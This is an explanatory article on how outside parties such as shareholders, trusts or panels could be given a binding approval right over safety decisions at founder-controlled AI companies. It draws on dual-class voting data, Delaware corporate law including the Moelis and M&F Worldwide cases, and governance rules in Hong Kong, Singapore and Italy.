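# Outside approval of safety decisions at founder-controlled AI companies

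## Who controls AI companies, and which decisions affect safety

Outside approval of safety decisions is a proposed check on AI companies whose founders control the shareholder vote. A company would need approval from people independent of the founders before taking certain steps, such as releasing a powerful new model. Those people might be the ordinary shareholders, a panel of trustees, the employees or a public body. Company law already has a similar practice: when a dominant shareholder wants to do business with the company, the directors often ask the other shareholders to approve the deal. Whether this approach could work for safety depends partly on who makes which decisions in an American company, and partly on the nature of safety decisions.

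### How a company divides power

An American business corporation divides power among its shareholders, directors and officers. The shareholders own the company. They elect the directors, normally at a yearly meeting, and vote on a few fundamental matters: mergers, changes to the charter (the company's founding document), the sale of nearly all its assets, and winding it up. The directors, acting as a board, manage the business or supervise the officers who do. The officers are the chief executive and the executives below, and they use authority the board delegates to them. Shareholders of a listed company can also put proposals on the ballot, but most are only advisory, so the board may ignore them even when they pass.

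The decisions reserved for shareholders do not include releasing an AI model or starting a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns. Legally, both are normally ordinary business decisions, like a carmaker's choice of a new engine. A shareholder who objects can sell their shares, vote against the directors at the next election or, in narrow circumstances, sue. Influence over a release is therefore exercised through the board, so it matters a great deal who can choose the directors.

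Lawyers call a person or group the controller of a company if they have enough votes, or enough votes plus managerial power, to decide the outcome of shareholder votes or who sits on the board. Shareholders who are neither the controller nor tied to the controller are the outside shareholders. Lawyers also call them "the minority", even when they own most of the company.

Two of the leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a wider duty than usual. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed before selling shares to the public, states that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into the charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for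 humanity's long-term benefit. The PBC form does not by itself give the affected people a vote or remove a controller's power to choose directors.

### Shares with unequal votes

Founders usually keep control of a listed company through dual-class shares, which are two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share. For example, suppose a company has 100 shares. If the founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each and the public holds 90 with one vote each, the founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the equity.

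If each founder share carries *k* votes, every other share carries one, and the founder owns a fraction *a* of the equity, the founder's share of the votes is *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*). The founder has a majority when *a* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9.1% with ten-vote shares and 4.8% with twenty-vote shares. This threshold rises if other people also hold high-vote shares. It falls if the company issues nonvoting stock, because that increases the total equity without adding votes.

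Such arrangements used to be unusual in the United States. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) uses a database of American initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) to show that about 10% of companies listing in 2000 had shares with unequal votes, compared with about 35% in 2025. The recent ones are mostly venture-backed technology companies still run by a founder. Supporters say that founders with long-range plans need protection from short-term market pressure. The Council of Institutional Investors, a longtime opponent of dual-class shares, says in Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) that the founder-knows-best approach can entrench managers and blind them to the need for a change of strategy.

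Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, sharpen the criticism by looking at how much of the company the controller owns. Where ownership is widely scattered, bad managers risk a takeover or dismissal. A majority owner cannot be dismissed but bears most of the loss from a bad decision. A controller with a small stake cannot be dismissed either, and bears little of the loss. If a founder who owns 4% pushes through a venture that destroys $1 billion of the company's value, the founder loses $40 million, and still benefits if the private gain is larger than that. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect this incentive to distort dealings between founder and company and the choice of strategy, and to lead founders to expand the company for its own sake, refuse good takeover offers and stay on as chief executive too long. They expect the distortion to grow steeply as the stake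 shrinks.

They call a controller with less than 15% of the equity a small-minority controller, and one with less than 5% a tiny-minority controller. From the governing documents of dual-class companies they calculated that more than 80% of controllers could go below 10% and still keep a lock on control, meaning over half the votes or the power to fill most board seats. The two founders of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, owned about 18% each after its 2017 listing and could have sold down to 1.4% each. At Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg needed at least 12.8% of the equity to keep his majority. A share reclassification that he carried with his own votes in 2016 would have cut that to about 4.3%, but the company dropped the plan the next year in the face of a shareholder lawsuit. (Bebchuk had submitted an expert report in that case.)

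Adams and Ferreira reviewed two decades of studies on whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value and judged them inconclusive. In their own data, chief executives of dual-class companies did not stay in office longer than others, which fits poorly with the idea that the shares exist to keep founders in place regardless of results. They also describe theoretical work in which separating votes from ownership makes it easier for a better manager to take over, because fewer shares have to change hands and the incumbent has less to bargain over. Reuters cites one study in which companies with several share classes outperformed over five and ten years, and another in which their higher valuation turned into a discount about seven to nine years after listing.

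All of this research is about whether unequal votes cost shareholders money. A dangerous AI system can also hurt people who own no shares, and a large stake does not make the controller bear that harm. So even proof that dual-class shares cost shareholders nothing would do little to settle the safety question.

### Who controls the leading developers

Founder control is common among the largest AI developers, though the legal arrangements differ considerably. In a May 2026 opinion article, *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, Whitehead credits Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's) with pioneering the model in which founders own a minority of the equity but keep voting control. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, became an AI developer by absorbing xAI, which makes the Grok models. It went public in June 2026, and its *S-1/A*, the amended registration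 document for the listing, put Musk's expected voting power at about 82.4%.

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that always carries 50.1% of the general vote. Each co-founder also holds about 3.2% of Class A, the stock that the public can buy, which carries 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI is still private, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that it does not plan to list before 2027.

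| Company | Who controls it | Voting share | Economic share | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Over 50% | At least 12.8% needed to keep the majority | 2016 | Bebchuk and Kastiel |
| Alphabet | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Voting control | A minority | May 2026 | Whitehead |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82.4% | About 42% | June 2026 | SpaceX; Adams and Ferreira |
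| Anthropic | Seven co-founders; a trust elects most directors | 50.1% jointly, plus about 11% on their own shares | About 22% of Class A | November 2026 | Anthropic; Financial Express |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes the directors | 26% | May 2026 | Whitehead |

Musk owns a large part of SpaceX and would lose money if its value fell, so he is not a small-minority controller in Bebchuk and Kastiel's sense. He also has the firmest control of the five. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports 8.2 billion one-vote shares and 5.3 billion ten-vote shares in mid-October, so the ten-vote class makes up 39% of the stock and carries 87% of the votes. Its holders also have a separate right to elect most of the board.

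At Anthropic, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect most directors, while others have enough votes to win general shareholder votes. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have "zero voice". That is a little strong, since they have one vote per share, but the prospectus, as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, warns buyers that they cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote".

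OpenAI fits the pattern least, because no founder has a voting majority there. Whitehead objects that many people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company, and that many of them joined after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, so that in practice power shifts towards him. Whitehead infers this shift from the boards' membership, and the foundation still has the legal right to dismiss the company's directors.

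Nasdaq lets a "controlled company" skip some of its requirements for independent directors, and both SpaceX and Anthropic qualify. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance.

### What counts as a safety decision

A safety decision is a company decision that changes the risk its AI systems pose to others. Most safety decisions fall into five kinds, which differ in who normally makes them and how long an objector would have to react. Companies vary, so what follows describes the usual pattern.

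One decision that affects safety is whether to start or continue a training run. Research leaders and senior officers choose when to launch, within a computing budget that the board approves. Planning takes months, but the staff watching a run may have only hours to decide whether a worrying result is reason to stop. Existing spending commitments discourage stopping. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Anthropic would still have to pay those bills during a pause. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow its development only together with the rest of the industry. If that is right, management has settled the general pace of training before anyone proposes a particular run.

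Before a model is released to the public, the developer's own staff can use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. A manager can grant that access within hours, without any announcement. This matters if thezvi is right that using AI systems to help improve AI systems is the core of Anthropic's business plan. Someone who could only block public releases might not hear about internal use until long afterwards.

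External release is the decision most people have in mind. The chief executive or a few senior officers usually make it after some weeks of testing, though a rival's launch can leave them only days for the final choice. They can reverse a release by switching the model off if it runs on the company's own servers, but they cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

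A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Officers draft changes to it, and the board or one of its committees commonly reviews or approves them. The process takes weeks or months. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which according to KSL had two members at the time of the October filing: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Of all safety decisions, framework changes are the most like the matters shareholders already vote on, because they are written down, come up seldom, and can generally wait for a meeting.

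Funding and staffing for safeguards can shrink without an obvious point at which an outsider could refuse the cuts. The board approves a yearly budget, but managers then move people and chips about week by week. A safety team that loses a tenth of its computing power every quarter has lost about a third of it by the end of the year, without anyone having proposed to weaken the team.

A listed company needs weeks to put a question to its shareholders, since it has to give notice, send out documents and collect the votes. That is fast enough for a change to the safety framework, and perhaps for a release planned well ahead. It is too slow for a training run that has started to go wrong, where only a small body that can meet the same day could help. That body would also need some legitimate authority. Who outside the controlling group would have the right to reject a safety decision, and would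 the rejection hold against a controller who can choose the directors and perhaps rewrite the rules?

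## Kinds of approval right and the legal instruments that create them

Outsiders can have a say in a company's decisions in at least six ways, but only two let them directly block a decision that the controller wants. We can compare them using a hypothetical lab whose own tests show that its new model could guide an amateur through a serious cyberattack. This result exceeds the danger threshold in the lab's published safety framework, but the chief executive still wants to release the model in three weeks.

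### Six kinds of say

An advisory vote lets shareholders express an opinion, but it doesn't bind the company. Even if 80% of them voted against releasing a model, the board could still release it. The result might embarrass the directors and make them worry about re-election, but they have much less to worry about if the controller decides who is elected.

A right to information entitles its holder to see particular facts or documents, such as the test results. The holder would learn that the model had crossed the line and could complain to the board or, if the terms allowed, to a regulator, but the release would go ahead on schedule. All the other powers still depend on information, because someone voting on a release needs the test results to make an informed decision.

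An appointment right is a right to elect or remove directors. Its holder can influence decisions but not make them, because directors must use their own judgment and owe their duties to the company, whoever chose them. A holder who could replace most of the board at once might well stop the release. A holder who had chosen two of nine directors could make sure the board discussed the test results, but the other seven could still outvote those two.

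Ratification is a shareholder vote endorsing a decision the board has made or proposed, and its legal effect is on later lawsuits. In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues explain that Delaware now shields most deals between a company and its controller from legal remedies if disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders properly approve them. The lab's board could ask shareholders to ratify the release, but if they refused, the board could still release the model unless it had promised beforehand to treat the vote as binding.

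If someone holds an approval right over a decision, it cannot take effect until they consent. A lab that wanted to release a model would have to ask the holder, who could refuse or insist on stronger safeguards before consenting. A halt power lets its holder stop something that is under way or about to begin, but the company doesn't have to ask permission. The holder could order the lab to hold the model back only if they heard about the release in time.

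Approval rights and halt powers differ most when the holder does nothing. Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks, but the panel takes a month to decide. The company must wait if the panel has an approval right, but can release the model on schedule if the panel has only a halt power. A halt power therefore suits emergencies that require action the same day, while an approval right suits rare decisions that the company can plan for. Neither lets the holder order the company to do something new, such as hiring more safety staff.

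The holder of an approval right may seldom have to refuse, since a lab that expected a refusal might fix the model before asking. Aran and Pollman observe in *Ousted*, a study of founders who lost the top job despite having control, that startup boards rarely hold contested votes. Members usually decide unanimously, knowing throughout who could block what.

### Why shareholder proposals are usually requests

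Shareholders can't give themselves a binding right just by passing a resolution at a meeting. Most large American companies choose Delaware law, and under section 141(a) of its corporation statute the board manages the company or directs those who do. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Court of Chancery Imposes Limits on Internal Governance Arrangements* (2024) quotes the two exceptions to this rule, which must appear in the statute itself or in the company's charter.

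Shareholders can also adopt bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the charter, but these have limits too. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), a union pension fund proposed a bylaw that would have made the software company CA repay the campaign costs of outsiders who won seats on its board. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that shareholders may use bylaws to regulate how a company makes decisions, but held that this bylaw would be invalid because it would have made directors pay even when their duties to the company required them to refuse. A bylaw forbidding the release of a flagged model would be even harder to defend, since it would dictate a business decision.

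Amending the charter would avoid this problem, but in Delaware the board has to propose an amendment before the shareholders can vote on it. In a founder-controlled company, outside shareholders also can't pass an amendment without the founder's support.

Shareholders of listed companies have long used federal Rule 14a-8 to put proposals on the company's own ballot, but the rule lets a company leave out a proposal that would be improper under state law. Shareholders therefore usually phrase their proposals as requests, such as asking the board to publish a report on AI risks or consider a new policy. The company can also object that a proposal concerns its ordinary business, and a lab's lawyer would probably argue that a product launch falls into that category.

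### Charter provisions and special shares

The charter is the most secure place for an approval right because section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law allows a charter to make exceptions to the board's authority to manage the company. Section 102(b)(1) also allows a charter to limit the directors' powers. A lab's charter could bar the company from releasing any model above a stated danger threshold unless a named body consents.

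The charter does not have to state the threshold itself. Delaware lets a charter provision depend on outside facts, including a finding by another person or body, as long as the charter explains clearly how those facts affect the provision. An independent testing institute could therefore decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) suggests a related technique, in which the charter refers to a separate shareholder agreement so that the parties can change the details more easily. Easier changes are also a risk for a safety right, because if the charter referred to whatever safety framework the lab had in force, managers could escape the approval right by editing the framework.

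A class vote is a charter provision that gives holders of one class of shares the right to approve certain decisions. For example, a lab could issue a single special share to an independent trust and require the trust's consent for certain releases. That share could carry almost no economic value and no other votes. The charter could instead give the right to the public shareholders as a class, so that the founder's high-vote shares would not count. Governments have used special shares this way, as the United States did with its golden share in US Steel.

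Investors in startups have relied on class votes for decades. Aran and Pollman list some actions that a class of venture investors can commonly block, including liquidating the company, amending its charter, declaring dividends, issuing debt, and changing the size of the board or the employee stock option pool. Investors get these rights because founders need their money, but founders with better offers can use the same technique for themselves. For example, the co-founders of the software company Palantir hold, through a trust, special shares that guarantee them at least 49.99% of the votes.

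Under Delaware case law, an act that the charter specifically prohibits can also be void, meaning it never had legal force. This is a strong remedy against an improper merger or share issue, which exists only in law, but it does little once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. To prevent the release, the holder of the charter right would need an injunction, a court order stopping it beforehand, and would have to learn of the release early enough to ask for one.

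### The Moelis dispute

The other way to create a binding right is a contract between the company and one or more of its shareholders. Crowe's review *Misalignment Under the Radar*, published by the research arm of the Council of Institutional Investors, cites a sample of 2,100 companies that went public between 2000 and 2020, 24% of which had an agreement giving some shareholders board seats or a veto over certain decisions. The cloud company Rackspace, for example, needed the consent of particular investors to hire or dismiss its chief executive.

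A long court fight over one of these agreements has largely settled what they can do. Ken Moelis, the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, signed the agreement with the bank in 2014, a day before its shares began trading. It required the board to get his written consent for 18 categories of action. Troutman Pepper's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Common Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) describes these as ranging from borrowing and issuing stock to paying dividends and dissolving the company. The agreement also secured a majority of the board seats for people he chose.

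Moelis held 96.8% of the votes at the time, so he hardly needed a contract. By the time a pension fund for Florida firefighters sued in March 2023, he had sold shares and held 40.4%, according to the *Annual Survey of Judicial Developments* (2025), but he still had the same vetoes.

On February 12, 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, rejected the bank's argument that the fund had waited too long. He reasoned that if the vetoes broke the statute, they were void, and a plaintiff's delay cannot make a void act valid.

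He ruled on the vetoes themselves on February 23. In his *Opinion Addressing the Validity of Provisions in a Stockholder Agreement*, Laster accepted that market practice favored such agreements but held that section 141(a) had to prevail. His test was whether the terms substantially limited the directors' freedom to use their own best judgment in managing the company. The 18 consent requirements failed that test, as did several terms about the board, including one that guaranteed Moelis's nominees their share of committee seats.

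Laster upheld some of the agreement. According to Justia's summary of *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Moelis could still designate a number of directors, and the bank still had to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected. So the contract could give him an appointment right, but an approval right over nearly everything the board did had to be in the charter.

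Companies and their lawyers objected, and the legislature acted within five months. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) became law on July 17 and took effect on August 1. It added section 122(18), which lets a company promise its shareholders not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of specified people or bodies. The section applies despite section 141(a) and covers older contracts as well as new ones. The only exception was for lawsuits already completed or pending on August 1, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

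The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster on January 20, 2026, without deciding whether he had been right about the vetoes. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain the reasoning in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. A company could lawfully have put the same vetoes in its charter, so using a contract instead made them at most voidable. A voidable term stands until somebody challenges it successfully, and an unreasonable delay can defeat the challenge. The comparable time limit was three years, but the pension fund sued nine years after the agreement and had no good excuse for the delay.

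The Delaware Supreme Court's Moelis ruling concerned a challenge to the terms as written. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) points out that a shareholder may still object later to a particular use of an old veto. A shareholder would therefore have trouble voiding the whole of a lab's longstanding safety agreement, but could sue when the veto holder blocked a release. The time limit protects founders' own vetoes in the same way.

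### What a contractual veto can do now

Section 122(18) makes a contractual safety veto possible, at least in theory. A large investor could make its funding conditional on a lab's promise not to release any model above an agreed danger threshold without a safety panel's consent. The section's list of people and bodies whose consent a contract may require is open-ended, so the panel's members probably would not have to be shareholders.

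The new section covers only contracts with current or prospective shareholders or beneficial owners of the stock. A company can still make similar promises to outsiders, such as a public body, under its older general power to make contracts in section 122(13). That provision lacks the words that set section 141(a) aside, so an outsider would be wise to acquire a share first.

The company must also receive something in return for its promise. According to the General Assembly's explanatory notes, this requirement distinguishes the new contracts from the bylaw in *CA v. AFSCME*, for which CA would have received nothing new. The requirement favors investors who are about to put in money, because people who already own their shares, or who own none, have less to offer.

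The notes describe further limits on how well such a contract would hold:

- A contract cannot override the charter, and a charter can deny the company the power to make this kind of contract at all.
- The holder can seek remedies only from the company. The section does not let a contract punish individual directors who break the promise.
- Directors keep their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care that they owe the company and its shareholders. A court can refuse to enforce a contract if making or performing it breaches those duties.

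If a lab broke a contractual promise to get approval before a release, money damages, the usual remedy, would be a poor one. An investor might show that the release reduced the value of its shares, but a safety panel would struggle to put a dollar figure on a danger that falls mainly on people outside the contract. The contract would have to help the holder of the approval right get an injunction quickly, for instance by requiring the lab to give notice several weeks before a release.

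Directors' duties can also weaken a veto in a less obvious way. Laster (2026) approved the settlement of *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.*, a case much like *Moelis*. Goosehead, an insurance business, had agreed with its founders and some early owners that its board needed their consent for seven types of action as long as the group held at least 10% of the stock. A shareholder sued after the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer and the share price fell by more than 21% in a day.

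The settlement includes a fiduciary out, a clause that lets Goosehead's board go ahead without the founders' consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it to. The board normally has to give the founders notice and a hearing first, and they can challenge its reasoning in court. The clause protects public shareholders from founders who no longer hold most of the votes.

In a lab's safety agreement, the same clause could have the opposite effect. Directors the founder had chosen might decide that their duties required them to release the flagged model, because losing the market to a rival would do the company severe harm. That argument would be weaker at a public benefit corporation, whose directors must also weigh the interests of the people the model might hurt. Leaving out the clause would strengthen the veto, but might make a judge less willing to enforce it.

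### Votes that shrink on listed matters

Hong Kong and Singapore limit founders in a different way. Both allow some companies to list with high-vote shares, up to a maximum of ten votes each, but their stock-exchange rules cancel the extra votes on certain questions. Hong Kong's rules, in force since 2018, reduce every share to one vote when shareholders consider:

- changes to the company's constitution
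- changes to the rights of a class of shares
- the appointment or removal of an independent director
- the appointment or removal of the auditors
- a voluntary winding-up.

Singapore's list is similar but also includes delisting and reverse takeovers, in which a company gains a listing by being absorbed into one that is already listed. A founder whose ten-vote shares turn 10% of the equity into a majority would have only 10% of the votes on any matter on the list.

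Equal voting still counts the founder's shares, whereas a majority-of-the-minority vote counts only shareholders independent of the controller. The difference is large where the founder owns a lot of stock. Elon Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX. If an American rule gave every share one vote on some question, he would still win alone unless more than about 72% of the other shares were voted against him. Equal voting would reduce the co-founders' power more at Anthropic, where most of their votes come from a single special share.

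### Directors chosen by the minority

Another approach leaves the decisions with the board and gives outside shareholders some of the seats. Since a 2005 reform, listed companies in Italy have elected directors from competing lists of candidates, a system known as slate voting. Shareholders with a minimum stake, between 0.5% and 4.5% depending on the company, can propose a list. At least one seat must go to the best-supported list whose backers have no connection to those behind the winning list. A controlling family can therefore choose nearly all the directors.

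A single minority director cannot outvote the rest of the board. In the example of the flagged model, that director would still see the board papers, could question the chief executive, and could demand that the minutes record an objection. In effect, Italy gives the minority a small appointment right that comes with a right to information.

In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argued that ordinary independent directors have little reason to stand up to a controller who can appoint and dismiss them. They proposed letting public investors elect some of the independent directors, or at least veto their appointment or removal. These directors would have a central role when the controller's interests diverged sharply from those of public investors, such as when the controller buys an asset from the company.

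Bebchuk and Hamdani wanted to leave the controller free to set the company's direction, so their directors would have a special role only in decisions where the controller's interests conflict with those of public shareholders. Most releases of a dangerous model would not involve that conflict. The founder and the public shareholders may both expect to profit, while the people at risk own no stock. A lab that wanted to use the proposal for safety would have to give these directors a second role, such as voting separately on any release above the danger line.

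### Adding safety decisions to a list

A lab could put safety decisions on a list of reserved matters in its charter, and a stock exchange or legislature could require it to. Copying the Hong Kong rule would not be enough, because that rule changes how the company counts votes on matters that already go to shareholders. Shareholders do not normally vote on model releases, so the lab would first have to require a shareholder vote on them and then decide whose votes counted.

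The items on the existing lists, such as replacing the auditor, are also easy to recognize. A model release is harder to define because it can happen in stages, first to the lab's own staff, then to a few business customers, then to everyone who pays. If the list covered only a "public release", the lab could release a model to its first million users without approval by calling that stage a preview.

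Goosehead's agreement shows how much a veto's scope depends on the wording of its exemptions. The founders' group originally had a veto over any material new line of business, except natural extensions of the existing one. The settlement exempts any new line that is similar, complementary or related to the existing business, so the veto covers little. An AI lab with a similar exemption could avoid a veto on almost every new model by describing it as an extension of the last one.

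Changes to the safety framework would be the easiest decisions to make subject to shareholder approval, since they can usually wait for a vote. The charter could require consent for any change that raises a danger threshold or removes a safeguard. It would also have to cover waivers, because a board that could not amend the framework might exempt a particular model from it instead.

Releases would need a narrower trigger, such as an outside tester's finding that a model had crossed a numerical threshold. Otherwise, shareholders would have to vote on every minor update and would soon stop reading the voting documents. Starting a planned training run could be added to the list in the same way, but a shareholder vote would be too slow for an emergency stop.

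## When a vote of the other shareholders counts: the conditions in corporate law

A lab that put safety decisions to its outside shareholders would have to decide what makes their approval valid. Delaware's courts have worked on that question for more than forty years in cases about deals between a company and its controller. Suppose a founder with 60% of a company's votes and 10% of its equity privately owns a data center worth $300 million and sells it to the company for $500 million. The founder gains $200 million on the sale but, as a shareholder, bears $20 million of the company's $200 million loss. The other shareholders bear the remaining $180 million, which is the founder's net gain. An ordinary shareholder vote on the purchase would not protect them, because the founder can outvote everyone else.

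### Fairness review

Judges normally leave business decisions alone. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith, and honestly believed they were serving the company (Seitz, 2024, *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation*). The court interferes only if the decision has no rational basis.

A controller who deals with the company and gets something the other shareholders don't share faces a much harsher test called entire fairness review, in which the controller normally has to prove that the deal was fair. The judge considers fair dealing and fair price together. Fair dealing covers the process: who started the deal, when, how the two sides negotiated, what the directors knew, and how the approvals came about. Fair price covers the economics of the deal.

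The choice between these standards often decides the lawsuit. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) notes that fairness cases depend heavily on facts, so they often survive a motion to dismiss, the defendant's first chance to end the case. The controller then has to hand over documents and either settle or pay for a trial. Under the business judgment rule, the court would dismiss most such complaints at that first stage.

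In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a majority owner bought out the minority after negotiations in which its own people sat on both sides. The court wrote that there is "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware". Over the following decades, deal lawyers tried to create a safe harbor and settled on two devices that imitate a negotiation between unrelated parties: a special committee of directors independent of the controller, and a majority-of-the-minority vote.

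At first, a controller who used one of these devices could only shift the burden of proof. The court held in *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985) and *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) that the shareholder who sued then had to show that the deal was unfair. This helped the controller win at trial, but not avoid a trial. The court had not yet decided what would happen if a controller used both devices.

### The conditions of M&F Worldwide

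The answer came from a buyout by Ronald Perelman, whose private company MacAndrews & Forbes owned 43.4% of M&F Worldwide, a business that printed bank checks and made licorice flavoring. In June 2011 MacAndrews & Forbes offered $24 a share for the rest of the stock, which had last closed at $16.96. Its offer letter promised that the deal would go ahead only if both a special committee and the holders of most of the shares MacAndrews & Forbes didn't own approved it. MacAndrews & Forbes could not waive the second requirement, so the outside shareholders had an approval right for this one deal. Holders of 65.4% of the minority stock approved it at a final price of $25 a share.

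Some shareholders sued anyway and lost. Writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp.*, Holland (2014) held that the business judgment rule applies when a controller uses both devices, approval by an independent committee of directors and a vote of the other shareholders. A merger between unrelated companies needs the approval of the directors and the shareholders, and a controller compromises both approvals. Using one device makes only one of them impartial again. Holland reasoned that a controller who publicly and irrevocably gives up the power to dictate either approval restores the protections of an ordinary merger. He set six conditions, and if the controller misses any of them, the court reviews the merger for fairness.

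The first condition is that the controller must accept both requirements from the outset. Otherwise the controller could bargain with the committee first and then, if the talks stalled, offer a shareholder vote instead of a higher price. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Flood v. Synutra International, Inc.* (2018), the controller had left the two requirements out of its first letter but added them before the committee hired a lawyer. The court accepted this because the two sides had not yet begun "economic horse trading".

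The committee must also be independent of the controller. Holland looked for ties large enough to affect a director's judgment. One member of the M&F committee had earned a significant sum in business with Perelman nine years earlier, and another member's law firm had earned $200,000 from companies connected to Perelman. The plaintiffs never showed that the money mattered to either man, so both counted as independent. A fifth director, Bruce Slovin, met the New York Stock Exchange's definition of an independent director but left the committee the day after it formed because he had current relationships that might raise questions.

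Third, the committee must be free to choose its own advisers and to reject the deal for good. The committee in *Kahn v. Lynch* lacked that second power. Alcatel, which owned about 43% of Lynch Communication Systems, wanted to buy the rest. It threatened to make a lower offer directly to the shareholders if the committee turned down $15.50 a share, and the committee gave in. By contrast, Perelman's company had promised not to bypass its committee.

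Even so, the M&F committee had no power to get a better deal elsewhere. MacAndrews & Forbes, which owned 43% of the company, said it wouldn't sell its shares, and other buyers were unlikely to want the company on those terms. Rejecting the offer would only have kept things as they were.

The fourth condition is that the committee must negotiate the price carefully, because a committee with full powers might still do no work. The M&F committee interviewed four financial advisers, hired one, and studied alternatives such as selling parts of the business. Holland had suggested in a footnote that a suspiciously low price could cast doubt on a committee's work. As Seitz notes, *Flood* overruled that language, so a shareholder challenging the committee's care must now find fault with how it worked.

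### Informed votes and free votes

The last two conditions concern the vote itself: the minority must be informed, and nobody may coerce them.

Shareholders usually rely on the committee's recommendation, so they need to know about anything that might have biased it. In *City of Dearborn v. Brookfield* (2024), the investment firm Brookfield had bought out the minority shareholders of TerraForm Power, a renewable-energy company it controlled. The committee's financial adviser, Morgan Stanley, held roughly $470 million of stock in Brookfield, the company the committee was negotiating with. The voting documents didn't mention this, which was one reason the Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue.

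A company doesn't have to put every fact in one place, though. In the Match case, the plaintiffs complained that the voting documents left out a committee member's past employment with the controller. The Court of Chancery found the vote informed because those documents referred readers to an annual report that described it, although few small investors would have looked there.

Coercion is harder to define. The plainest kind is a threat, which MacAndrews & Forbes had tried to rule out by writing in its offer letter that a refusal would not harm its future relationship with the company. Dell Technologies, by contrast, left a threat in place in 2018 while it negotiated to buy out a class of shares that tracked its stake in the software company VMware. Dell's charter let it convert those shares by force, on terms the holders expected to be bad. In 2020 Vice Chancellor Laster refused to dismiss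 the holders' lawsuit, because they might have voted for the buyout to avoid a forced conversion.

A company can also coerce shareholders by tying a bad proposal to a good one. In *Sciabacucchi v. Liberty Broadband* (2017), the cable company Charter Communications asked its shareholders to approve a sale of stock to its largest shareholder, Liberty Broadband. They couldn't reject the sale without losing two acquisitions they wanted, so the Court of Chancery gave their approval no weight.

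The M&F plaintiffs argued that a minority vote is poor protection because arbitrageurs, traders who buy shares after a deal is announced, will approve almost anything that pays more than the market price. Holland answered that this only describes investors' motives, and that a vote is voluntary even if the voters want a quick profit. The test therefore protects shareholders' freedom to choose, but it does nothing to prevent short-sighted choices or harm to people who own no shares.

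### From buyouts to every controller deal

*M&F Worldwide* concerned a freeze-out, a merger in which the controller buys out all the other shareholders. For the next ten years, lawyers disagreed about whether other deals with a controller also needed both devices.

The Match case settled this in April 2024. IAC, a media company run by Barry Diller, held 98.2% of the votes in Match Group, the owner of several dating services, and wanted to separate from it. IAC first proposed that Match borrow $1.8 billion to help pay a $2 billion dividend, most of which would go to IAC, and take on about $1.7 billion of IAC's debt. A committee of three directors negotiated the dividend down to $850 million and secured another 2% of the new company for Match's minority shareholders, who then approved the deal. One of the three directors, Thomas McInerney, was IAC's former chief financial officer, and he took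 the committee's last counterproposal to IAC's chief executive.

The defendants argued that in deals other than freeze-outs, either the committee's approval or a vote of the other shareholders was enough by itself. Chief Justice Seitz disagreed. He reasoned that the danger comes from the controller's influence over the company, which is the same whether the deal is a merger, a sale of assets or a spinoff. He also held that every member of the committee had to be independent. The plaintiffs had made a plausible case that McInerney was not, so their lawsuit could go ahead.

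A shareholder vote matters much more when there is no controller. In *Corwin v. KKR* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule applies to a merger approved by an informed, uncoerced vote of the disinterested shareholders, unless the merger calls for fairness review. The judges trusted shareholders to decide when no one could punish them for voting no.

### What the 2025 statute changed

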